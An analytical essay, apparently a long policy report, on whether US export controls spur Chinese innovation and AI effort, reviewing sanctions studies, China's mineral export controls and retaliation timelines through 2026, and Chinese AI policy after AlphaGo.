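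Chip sales and a slowdown by the rival can move a country's effort in opposite directions. An invented country that reacts strongly to its rival, with k = 0.8, g = 20 and a drag of a = 1, settles at an effort of 100 when y is 100. If chip sales cut y to 90 and the drag to 0.9, its effort rises to (72 + 20)/0.9, or about 102. If the rival slows down instead, so that y falls to 90 but the drag stays at 1, its effort falls to 92.

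Beijing's reasons for refusing chips also apply poorly to an American slowdown. If an American laboratory trained its models more slowly, that would not make China dependent on anything or take customers from Huawei. China might slow down too, or it might use the time to catch up, and its treatment of the H200 is little evidence either way.

If Beijing put little trust in chip sales because Washington could stop them at any time, it would have at least as much reason to distrust a promise to slow AI development, which a laboratory could break without anyone in China noticing.

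## What studies of Chinese firms show about sanctions and innovation

Economists disagree about whether Chinese companies do more research or less after losing access to American technology. Several groups have studied this by comparing companies that Washington cut off with similar ones it left alone. This is a better way to measure the effect of American controls than looking at national spending or market shares, which also reflect subsidies and the AI boom.

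### How difference-in-differences works

If a Chinese firm files more patents after being sanctioned, that does not by itself show that the sanction caused the increase. Chinese patent applications grew from 25,000 in 2000 to 1.4 million in 2018, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2021), so almost any group of Chinese firms would have filed more patents after a given date than before it.

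Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group hit by a policy with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose that sanctioned firms filed 10 patents each before a sanction and 18 after it, while similar unsanctioned firms went from 10 to 15. Patents at the sanctioned firms rose by 8, but 5 of those would probably have come anyway, since the unsanctioned firms also gained 5. The estimated effect of the sanction is therefore 3 patents per firm.

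Comparing sanctioned firms with unsanctioned ones works only if both groups would have grown at the same pace without the sanction. Nobody can observe that, so economists check whether the groups grew at similar rates beforehand. The Entity List makes a fair comparison difficult because American officials choose companies partly for their technological strength, and strong companies may already have been growing faster.

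The method also misses anything that affects both groups equally. If Beijing answered the sanction with subsidies that added 4 patents to every firm, the later figures would be 22 and 19, and the estimated effect would still be 3.

### The China Rule of 2007

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an older policy that provides an unusually good comparison group. In July 2006 BIS published a draft rule restricting exports to China of 77 categories of civilian goods that could help its military. After public comments and a review by several agencies, BIS dropped 18 categories and controlled the other 59 from June 2007. The controlled goods included machine tools, jet engines, lasers and instruments for testing semiconductor wafers. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a product was for military use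 in China, and many avoided doubtful customers.

The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. BIS chose which products to drop based on their military use, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold them, so the choice was not random. But both groups bought specialised foreign goods that BIS had considered controlling, so they were far more alike than two arbitrary sets of firms. The economists also compared firms within the same county and year, so that local booms and subsidies open to every firm in a county would not affect the comparison.

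Affected firms' purchases of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent in value relative to the comparison group. Their purchases of these goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so suppliers in other countries filled only part of the gap. Their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1 percent, patent applications by 41.3 percent and the number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Research and patenting had moved in parallel in the two groups before the rule, but diverged soon after it and stayed apart until the data ended in 2013.

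The response therefore passes the tests of timing and size against trend, but the subjects of the new patents match the controlled goods less closely. Patents related to those goods rose by 65.1 percent and other patents by 41.6 percent, but the related ones were so few to begin with that roughly three-quarters of the extra patents were on other subjects. Those patents may still have been a reaction to the controls, because a firm that can no longer buy a part can redesign its product to do without it.

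Chinese suppliers responded more narrowly. Those that made the controlled kinds of goods and sold to affected firms increased their patents related to those goods by 361 percent, while their other patents hardly changed. A ban creates customers for domestic toolmakers through this same process, which was observed more than a decade before the chip controls.

The 361 percent increase amounts to only about 0.07 extra patents per supplier per year, or roughly 90 a year across all 1,321 suppliers. Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, the earliest available. The sample probably contains too many successes, because a company that had developed a working substitute by then was more likely to be selling it to an affected firm than one that had tried and failed.

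Only about a third of the firms reported any R&D in an average year before the rule, and the statistical scale gives a lot of weight to firms that start from nothing, so the 49.1 percent rise in R&D doesn't mean that a typical firm raised its budget by half. When the economists matched each affected firm with a very similar one, they could no longer distinguish the R&D effect from zero, though the patent effects remained. With another method, the R&D effect remained but the rise in total patents did not, perhaps because that method needed a much smaller sample. The rise in patents related to the controlled goods remained under both methods.

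The response was concentrated in private firms. This is weak evidence that state-owned firms did not react, because the sample had only 972 yearly observations of them, compared with 70,311 of private firms.

### The Entity List and the loss of American partners

*Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), by four World Bank economists, found the opposite effect for companies on the Entity List. The economists started with about 28,000 Chinese firms that patented regularly, 182 of which Washington had sanctioned. For their main estimates, they compared firms that BIS added between 2013 and 2019 with unsanctioned firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories.

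Sanctioned firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than matched firms that were not sanctioned. The drop was 14.0 percent when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them, a common measure of quality. International applications, meaning those to the American or European patent office or through the UN's patent agency, fell by about 16 percent. A method designed for sanctions that hit firms in different years gave a drop of about 24 percent in total patents, so it is more certain that patenting fell than by how much.

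The average combines a drop of about 19 percent in patents filed by firms that had worked with American inventors before the sanction with a rise of about 56 percent among firms that had not. The rise seems to come mainly from firms filing patents in more years than before, since the economists found no clear increase when they counted only years in which a firm filed at least one.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the sanctions hurt innovation by breaking up research partnerships, and they found that sanctioned firms named fewer American inventors on later patents. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018, may have caused some of that damage. Other researchers found that Chinese scientists with American co-authors published less after it began. Cao and colleagues controlled for anything that affected a whole sector in a given year,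 but they matched firms on their patents, not their American partners. If the sanctioned firms had more American partners than the firms they were matched with, the campaign would have hurt them more.

Total patenting barely fell at firms in the top tenth of their industry by stock of patents, but it fell about 15 percent at the rest. If the same is true of the very strongest companies, it helps explain why Huawei could keep developing chips under sanctions that would have crippled a weaker company.

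The effects also reached firms that Washington had not sanctioned. Those in the same technological fields as important sanctioned firms filed about 7 percent fewer patents. Patenting rose slightly in fields that supplied ideas to the sanctioned ones. The estimates imply about 5 percent more patents in a field if a tenth of the citations to its patents came from sanctioned fields. (The paper's conclusion credits this gain to "downstream" fields, but the tables show it in upstream ones.) The economists found no clear gain in these fields' high-technology or international patents, which would matter most for advanced chips. A January 2025 revision of the paper reached the same overall conclusion about sanctioned firms.

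### More patents from smaller companies

Other economists studying the same Entity List have found more innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) compared 30 sanctioned companies with other companies on mainland China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Patent applications rose by about 94 percent. The paper gives the increase as 66 percent, but its estimate is 0.66 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to the higher figure. R&D spending as a share of revenue rose by about 2.7 percentage points.

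These estimates deserve less weight than the World Bank's. The study covers only thirty sanctioned companies and compares them with almost every other company on the exchanges, including many that American officials would not consider sanctioning. The rise in patents also appears in the same year as the sanction. Research usually takes longer than that, so the first extra applications probably covered inventions the companies already had.

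The R&D result has a further problem, because a company's R&D rises as a share of revenue if its revenue falls, even if its spending stays the same. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, who work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, studied the accounts of 149 sanctioned companies in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026). Revenue fell by 58 percent relative to similar companies, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. A company that spends 5.5 percent of its revenue on R&D, the average in the stock-exchange sample, needs to lose only a third of its revenue for that share to rise by 2.7 points with no extra spending.

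Albertson and colleagues found no significant change in solvency, the ability to meet debts, and concluded that sanctions shrink companies but generally don't force them out of business. The sample favors that result because it includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after the sanction, which leaves out those that quickly closed or stopped reporting. The fall in revenue may also overstate the loss to Chinese industry, because the researchers could not see whether sanctioned companies had moved business into new firms that were not on the list.

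A larger study, *Trading Quality for Quantity* (2025), found that sanctioned manufacturers filed more patent applications but that the quality of their patents fell, judging by how many won fast approval. The fall was mainly in state-owned firms and in fields that Chinese industrial policy did not favour. The study covers 2,891 publicly traded manufacturers from 2015 to 2023 and counts a manufacturer as sanctioned if Washington had listed its parent company.

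| Study | American action | Firms affected | Patent applications | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | China Rule of 2007 | Importers of 59 kinds of good | Up 41% | R&D up 49% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Firms that patent regularly | Down 10% | Citation-weighted patents down 14% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | 30 companies on stock exchanges | Up about 94% | R&D up 2.7 points as a share of revenue |
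| *Trading Quality for Quantity* | Entity List | Manufacturers on stock exchanges | Up | Patent quality down |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 companies with published accounts | Not measured | Revenue down 58% |

Most of the research finds an increase in innovation. Albertson and colleagues cite four other papers in which the Entity List raised patenting, R&D or other measures of innovation. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary paper by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), also found increases among sanctioned companies, their competitors and their Chinese suppliers. But several of these papers study overlapping sets of companies, so their results are not independent.

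### Why the results conflict

A firm that can no longer import a machine tool knows what it lacks and can pay someone to make a substitute, but a firm that loses its American co-inventors loses some of its ability to invent. The World Bank's own figures support this explanation, since sanctioned firms without American partners patented more, as the importers did after 2007.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Trade War*, found that American tariffs on Chinese exports reduced R&D and patent filings in China. Tariffs take away export income that could have paid for research, whereas export controls make research on substitutes more valuable by removing the foreign competitor from the home market.

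The firms also started from very different positions. Only 12 percent of the importers in the 2007 study filed any patent in an average year before the rule. The companies on the Entity List averaged 81 patents a year between 2006 and 2017, though a few giants pulled that average up. A firm with almost no patents can raise its patenting by 40 percent much more easily than a technology leader can.

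Washington's policy also changed between the two periods. The 2007 rule left most civilian trade legal, and Chinese firms could still hire, visit and learn from Americans. A company sanctioned after 2018 faced export controls, tariffs and political suspicion at the same time. The later studies also follow many companies for only two or three years, compared with six years for the importers, so a substitute that takes five years to develop would not appear in them.

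Economists still disagree about the Entity List itself, and these differences don't explain why. Some of the disagreement probably comes from which comparison firms the studies chose and which kind of patent they counted. A company that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to pay for foreign patents, so the 16 percent fall in international applications may partly reflect smaller sales abroad. But the World Bank economists also found a fall in total patents, which include domestic ones.

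### What patents measure in China

Chinese governments at every level have paid firms to apply for patents, and ITIF argues that this led inventors to file far more applications than their discoveries justified. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a subsidy that sanctioned and unsanctioned firms both receive. The results could still be distorted if officials favoured sanctioned firms, or if those firms filed more patents to show that they supported self-reliance. Governments have since phased out the subsidies, according to *Trading Quality for Quantity*, but much of the data comes from the years when they were in force.

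The studies also count different kinds of patents. Liu and colleagues included utility patents, which cover smaller improvements and are easier to get, while Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents. To check whether the rise after 2007 reflected real innovation, Liu and colleagues looked separately at invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted. Those rose too, which is reassuring, though a granted patent can still be worth little.

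An extra Chinese patent in 2020 is also probably weaker evidence of new technology than one in 2008. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, used machine learning to analyse Chinese patents and found that they had become narrower and less innovative as their numbers soared. Their use of foreign knowledge had also declined sharply.

The problem is worse for AI. VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* explains that existing methods of identifying AI patents miss many and wrongly include others. Many Chinese AI companies also publish their models openly, and chipmakers keep secret much of what they know about raising yields. A laboratory that found a way to train a good model on fewer chips might never patent the method.

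### What carries over to AI chips

The suppliers' response after 2007 is the finding most likely to apply to AI chips, and the rising market shares of Chinese chip designers and toolmakers are consistent with it. But the size of the response may differ, because in 2007 a Chinese supplier could still buy most of the foreign equipment it needed to make a substitute. Washington now controls exports of chipmaking machines too, so a Chinese chip designer may have plenty of customers and still be unable to get enough chips manufactured.

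The World Bank's results are more relevant to losing access to people than to losing access to products. Chinese chip factories and toolmakers that lost American engineers under the October 2022 rules were in a similar position to the firms that lost American co-inventors, and may have become less inventive for the same reason. A control could make those companies want to innovate more but leave them less able to do it.

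Either study would be hard to repeat for the October 2022 rules, because those rules apply to the whole country and no similar group of Chinese AI companies kept its access to Nvidia's best chips. An economist could compare heavy and light users of those chips, but the heavy users also gained most from the AI boom. Of the patent studies described here, only *Trading Quality for Quantity* has data running past 2022, and it deals with the Entity List rather than the October 2022 rules.

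### A firm's response and a government's

A Chinese firm that loses an American supplier has a commercial reason to look for a substitute, whatever it thinks about rivalry between the two countries. It would do much the same if an earthquake had destroyed the supplier's factory. The rise in R&D after 2007 is good evidence that cutting firms off from American suppliers can stimulate their research, but it doesn't show that Beijing adjusts its national effort in response to Washington's moves.

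Difference-in-differences is also badly suited to detecting a government's reaction, because it compares sanctioned firms with unsanctioned ones, and a national subsidy, a Five-Year Plan or a rule on buying Chinese equipment affects both. Even a very large reaction by Beijing could leave these estimates unchanged. Help aimed at the sanctioned firms, however, would make them look more resilient than they were. Russia's government compensated sanctioned companies in this way, with subsidies, contracts and loans, according to research that Albertson and colleagues review.

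Economists have not yet used studies like these to test whether Chinese companies cut back their research once they can buy American products again. Washington removed a few companies from the Entity List, but Albertson and colleagues still counted them as sanctioned to capture any lasting stigma.

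## China's own export controls as retaliation

Export controls are easier to interpret than company research or chip subsidies because China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announces them on a specific date and sometimes names the foreign measure that provoked them. We can therefore count the days between an American move and the Chinese reply.

### A licensing system on the American model

China adopted its Export Control Law in October 2020. CSIS finds that it borrows heavily from the American system, including the lists of controlled goods and restricted organisations. One article lets China take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese interests. China's commerce ministry had published a draft in June 2017, ten months before the ZTE ban, so the law cannot have originated as a response to the bans on ZTE and Huawei.

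American controls work because few suppliers outside Washington's reach can make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. China had a comparable hold over certain minerals, though not over chips. It produces nearly all of the world's new gallium, which goes into radar and power chips, and most of the world's germanium, which goes into infrared sights and optical fibre. The minerals also include antimony, which arms makers need for ammunition, and the heavy rare earths, a group of metals that keep magnets working at high temperatures in missiles and electric cars.

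The world uses these materials in small quantities, but a factory that runs out of one often has no substitute. Refiners get gallium and germanium as by-products of aluminium and zinc production, so higher prices do not quickly increase supply.

An export licence requirement can put pressure on foreign buyers without banning exports. The Chinese exporter has to tell the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) who will use the material and for what, so the foreign buyer has to reveal its own customers. The ministry can then approve the sale, ask more questions, delay a decision or refuse, and a chipmaker with three months' stock does not know which to expect. Officials can refuse sales to a missile maker while approving them for a car maker, and they can tighten or relax controls overall without changing the rules.

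In January 2026, China imposed targeted export controls on Japan. According to CSIS, Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 percent in the first two months, and rare-earth shipments fell by 78 percent. MOFCOM justified the measures as a way to curb Japanese "remilitarization", so China now uses its export-control system in disputes unrelated to American chip policy.

### Replies to chip controls, then to tariffs

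China's first specific response to the October 2022 chip controls targeted imports from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review of the company on 31 March 2023. In May it said it had found serious security problems, which it did not describe, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products.

The Micron review came 175 days after the October controls and 106 days after BIS put YMTC, one of Micron's Chinese competitors, on the Entity List. Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment the same day the review began. Any of these could have prompted the review. Beijing also had a commercial reason, because the ban took customers from a competitor of China's memory makers.

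The mineral controls followed foreign moves much more closely. On 3 July 2023, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, three days after the Netherlands published new controls on chipmaking equipment. Washington had pressed for those Dutch rules, and CSIS notes that BIS claimed authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. That October, China announced licence requirements for graphite three days after BIS tightened its chip thresholds. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but graphite goes mostly into batteries, so it was a poor match for controls on chips.

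China's export controls followed an American move most closely in December 2024. On December 2, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and added 140 Chinese entities to its Entity List. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also promised stricter checks on graphite exports and barred sales of dual-use goods to the American military. Observers widely saw this as retaliation for the chip rules, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing probably prepared the ban in advance, since a ministry could not write one overnight and the press had been reporting on the American plans for months.

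In 2025 the main provocation was tariffs. On 4 February, the day a new 10 percent American tariff took effect, China announced that exporters would need licences for tungsten, tellurium and three other metals. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, it extended the requirement to seven rare earths. The rare earth controls hurt foreign industry far more than the gallium rule had, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. China first used its most powerful export control in a dispute over tariffs rather than AI.

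Chip policy and tariffs became hard to separate in May. BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, warning that using them might break American rules. By CSIS's account, China then stopped exporting rare earths altogether. Washington responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no obvious military importance, and by suspending licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June China agreed to license rare earths again. In return, the United States agreed to lift the new restrictions and allow sales of the H20.

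The American software ban was partly a response to the loss of Chinese minerals, though it looks like an escalation in a list of only American moves. An account that covers only how China reacts to Washington leaves out American responses like this one.

### The affiliates rule and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its "affiliates" rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. China replied ten days later, on 9 October, with rules that would require foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to sell certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. China also announced controls on lithium-battery technology and some industrial diamonds (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

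These rules closely copied American ones. Their coverage of goods made abroad resembled the US foreign direct product rule, and China added a 50 percent ownership rule of its own. Officials would also decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, almost the same threshold that BIS had set in October 2022.

The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Eight of the ten days between the affiliates rule and China's package fell in China's national holiday, and the package ran to several long announcements with technical lists. Officials must have drafted most of it before the rule, which seems to have determined the package's timing more than its contents.

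Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff the next day. On 30 October he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend the affiliates rule and the October rare-earth rules for a year. China also suspended its December 2024 mineral ban.

| Foreign move | Chinese response | Days | What it answered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Micron review, 31 March 2023 | 175 | Chip policy, probably | Ended in a purchase ban in May 2023 |
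| Dutch equipment controls, 30 June 2023 | Gallium and germanium licences, 3 July 2023 | 3 | Chip policy | In force |
| Tighter US chip rules, 17 October 2023 | Graphite licences, 20 October 2023 | 3 | Chip policy | In force |
| US memory controls and listings, 2 December 2024 | Mineral ban on the US, 3 December 2024 | 1 | Chip policy | Suspended |
| US tariff, 4 February 2025 | Licences for five metals, same day | 0 | Tariffs | In force |
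| US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | 2 | Tariffs | In force |
| US affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | Wide rare-earth rules, 9 October 2025 | 10 | Export controls in general | Suspended |

China suspended the two harshest measures and kept the ordinary licence requirements. In Alaska Native News, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, likewise describes the suspension as covering restrictions specific to the United States and not "China's export-control regime". Each quarrel has lengthened China's list of goods that need a licence, and the list did not shrink when the quarrel ended.

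China suspended the mineral ban in return for American concessions that included lower tariffs and relief from the affiliates rule. The controls on high-bandwidth memory, which had provoked the ban, stayed in force. China also gave up the 0.1 percent rule, but it lost almost nothing by doing so because the rule had not yet taken effect.

By contrast, lifting a purchase ban doesn't bring back customers who have moved to other suppliers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because its business there had never recovered from such a ban.

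### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Foreign data centres now need American approval to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS saw a high risk that chips sent to those five countries would end up in China, according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). But Chinese companies can still rent capacity inside the United States and use foreign data centres for systems that recommend content (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026).

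MOFCOM replied the next day that China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It also asked for talks (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Washington did not withdraw the rule. Xi and Trump met warmly at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

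China's suspension of its December 2024 mineral ban was due to expire on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. On 24 November MOFCOM instead extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. Because Beijing had to act to keep the ban suspended, the extension is better evidence of restraint than simply not imposing new controls would have been.

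On 9 November, a week before BIS acted, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth rules by only two months. The earlier suspension had lasted a year. Glaser thinks the new end date is meant to roughly match the expiry of the wider trade truce on 10 January, which explains the short extension better than a quiet warning over the chip rule does.

By 5 December, 19 days after the American rule, MOFCOM had announced no countermeasure that it linked to the rule. The closest possibility is a set of export controls on legged robots, announced on 30 November and due to start on 29 December. The controls also cover robot joints and AI tools (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). MOFCOM justified them by citing the robots' military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and had notified other governments in advance (Xinhua,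 2026, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*).

The robot controls could be undeclared retaliation, but withholding robots does nothing to restore Chinese access to rented chips. If the controls respond to an American measure, it is more likely to be the limits that Washington placed on imports of advanced robots in the summer. MOFCOM had another chance to retaliate openly on 1 December, when it protested against an American advisory that warned companies about Chinese laws. It again complained about American export controls but announced no countermeasure, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

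The truce alone does not explain this restraint, because China had retaliated during the truce months earlier. On 31 July 2026 Washington added more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour list. Five days later China tightened controls on drone parts for the United States, put six American entities on a countermeasure list and opened an investigation into imported office equipment, but left its mineral controls unchanged. MOFCOM also blamed a series of American restrictions on telecoms, drones, routers and undersea cables, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

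Chip policy drew a milder response. When Washington extended its chip controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in May 2026, MOFCOM only issued a protest in early June, as reported in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). China has so far responded only with statements to both of the year's main American chip measures, although it took action over measures on forced labour and telecoms. This is evidence against the view that chip controls provoke Beijing more than anything else Washington does.

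One explanation is that Beijing now treats minerals and chips as one bargain. Stan describes an unwritten understanding in which Washington holds off on new technology controls and China keeps exporting critical minerals. Restoring the ban would have ended that understanding and deprived China of its best argument against the next American rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Beijing blames the latest rule on divisions within the Trump administration and wants to protect its relationship with Trump himself.

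Beijing may also be waiting to reply. Its slowest reply to an American export control since 2023 took ten days, but it has never before had an expiring truce that let it use a reply as leverage. On 25 November, the day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China. If China restores the mineral ban in January, it will be hard to tell whether it is responding to the tariff or the chip rule.

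### The draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, a month before the remote-access rule, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

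This would be an odd form of retaliation, since it would do Americans little harm. They could keep using Chinese models online and downloading the open ones. It also has no obvious trigger. MOFCOM published the draft four days before it protested against Washington's order that its civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) dates that protest to 20 October.

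Imitation is a more plausible explanation. The worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in January 2025 and later dropped would have controlled the most advanced closed models as well as chips, and it too exempted open models. China may have copied that design, though any government that wanted to control models without damaging open-source work might arrive at something similar.

The most likely motive is to protect know-how. Chinese companies now have much more AI technology that foreigners would like to acquire than they did when the Export Control Law passed. Beijing has used such rules defensively before. In August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies and so gained a veto over the sale. Beijing was reacting to an American move, but its purpose was to keep a Chinese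 asset in China.

MOFCOM says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse. Whatever the main motive, the draft restricts where Chinese AI technology can go and does not commit anyone to developing more of it.

### Why a ban is easier to withdraw than a chip programme

China's export controls follow foreign measures much more closely than its spending does. Since July 2023 China has used them to answer particular foreign measures within ten days, whereas the Big Fund has raised new money about every five years and Document No. 8 came two years after the ZTE ban. China has also suspended two of its harshest controls, but there is no comparable case in which it cut chip subsidies because Washington had eased off.

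Much of this difference comes from how easily each measure can be reversed. MOFCOM can impose or suspend an export ban by issuing a short notice. Exporters lose some sales in the meantime, but the mines and refineries are still there when the ban ends. A chip factory takes years to build and ties up money, engineers and bank loans. If the government stops halfway, it will have paid most of the cost without getting any chips.

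China can use an export ban in negotiations in a way that it can't use a half-built factory. Beijing has a reason to suspend a ban at some point, since a threat wins concessions only if the other side expects relief in return. A suspended ban also keeps much of its value, because China can bring it back within days.

The longer China keeps a ban on mineral exports in force, the less leverage it is likely to have next time, which is another reason to suspend the ban early. Every interruption encourages foreign buyers to pay for mines, refineries and substitutes elsewhere, much as American chip bans created customers for Chinese toolmakers. American officials have also been urging other rich countries to reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals.

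China's announced suspensions of export controls can overstate how far it has eased them. According to Stan, American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly even while the truce held. Actual exports are therefore a better measure of easing than announcements.

We can't infer much from this retaliation about k in Richardson's equation, which measures how strongly China's AI effort responds to America's. China uses mineral controls to try to change American policy. If they work, Chinese companies regain the chips or software they had lost and need substitutes less, so strong retaliation could accompany weaker effort at home. Retaliation could also give China more time for a chip programme that continues regardless, just as the push for Chinese design software continued after the bargain of June 2025.

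Retaliation of this kind also requires a specific measure to respond to, such as a tariff or a listing. If an American laboratory delayed its next model by a year, MOFCOM would have no measure to retaliate against and no countermeasure to suspend in return.

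## The Chinese response to ChatGPT

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 showed China what American AI could do. The launch involved no ban or tariff for MOFCOM to answer. Chinese leaders had seen one such demonstration before, when a computer program beat the best human players of Go, a board game invented in China.

### AlphaGo and the AI plan of 2017

The program was AlphaGo, made by the British company DeepMind, and it was American only in that Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player. Two months later China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

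Two professors who had advised the government on the plan called AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. They said it made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, makes the same comparison in an essay for the Asia Society. The professors were anonymous, and Kai-Fu Lee's business stood to gain from excitement about Chinese AI, but events at the time also suggest that the match had an effect. Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" in 2016 peaked right after the match, and in April military thinkers held a workshop on what it meant for command decisions. In February 2017 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said it would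 fund a national deep-learning laboratory at the search company Baidu. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI when a Western machine* describes the laboratory as clearly modelled on DeepMind.

But Chinese officials already had plans for AI before the match. In 2015 the State Council issued its "Internet Plus" policy for spreading digital technology through the economy. Four agencies then wrote a three-year AI plan to carry it out, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, which aimed for an AI market of roughly 100 billion yuan by 2018. On 9 March 2016, the day Lee Sedol lost his first game, Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told *Science and Technology Daily* reporters at China's annual political meetings that the academy was already launching an "AI 2.0" plan to seize the technological high ground (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *围棋人机大战*). The draft Five-Year Plan that China published that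 month also named AI as a future source of growth.

Such a programme would have taken more than an afternoon to draw up. Another delegate thought the match might act as a "detonator" for AI research, which seems about right, because the groundwork was already in place.

AI 2.0 moved rather slowly if AlphaGo was a Sputnik moment. In July 2016, four months after the match, the government announced 15 large science projects for the years to 2030, and AI was not among them. It added AI 2.0 as the sixteenth in February 2017. The Obama administration had begun publishing reports on AI policy in October 2016, and some analysts noticed similarities between those reports and China's national AI plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). In the plan, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and said that the main developed countries were hurrying out strategies for it. American policy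 papers may therefore have influenced the plan at least as much as AlphaGo did.

China also had domestic motives. Ding considers economic benefit the main immediate reason for its interest in AI. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* describes two other readings of the plan, as a legacy of central planning and as a manoeuvre by the officials who wrote it. Ding's evidence gives some support to the second, since the plan put a new office under the Ministry of Science and Technology and did not mention the three other agencies that had shared the earlier three-year plan.

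AlphaGo probably made an existing proposal a higher priority. Without AlphaGo, China would still have had a national AI plan, though perhaps a later or less ambitious one. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan by 2020, about ten times its estimated output in 2017.

### Chinese AI policy at the end of 2022

By 2020 many people in the Communist Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a 2025 paper by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Chinese companies dominated the global facial recognition market, and the party felt secure enough to discipline its internet companies. It halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated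 the ride-hailing company Didi days after its American listing. It also destroyed much of the private tutoring industry.

The CAC became the main regulator of AI in these years. It wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see on news, video and shopping apps, and for "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes. An earlier Carnegie Endowment paper (2023) explains that information control was a central goal of both sets of rules. The CAC worried that apps that showed each user different stories would displace the ones the party wanted people to see. It also set up a registry where companies had to file their algorithms, and its staff learned what they could usefully ask for.

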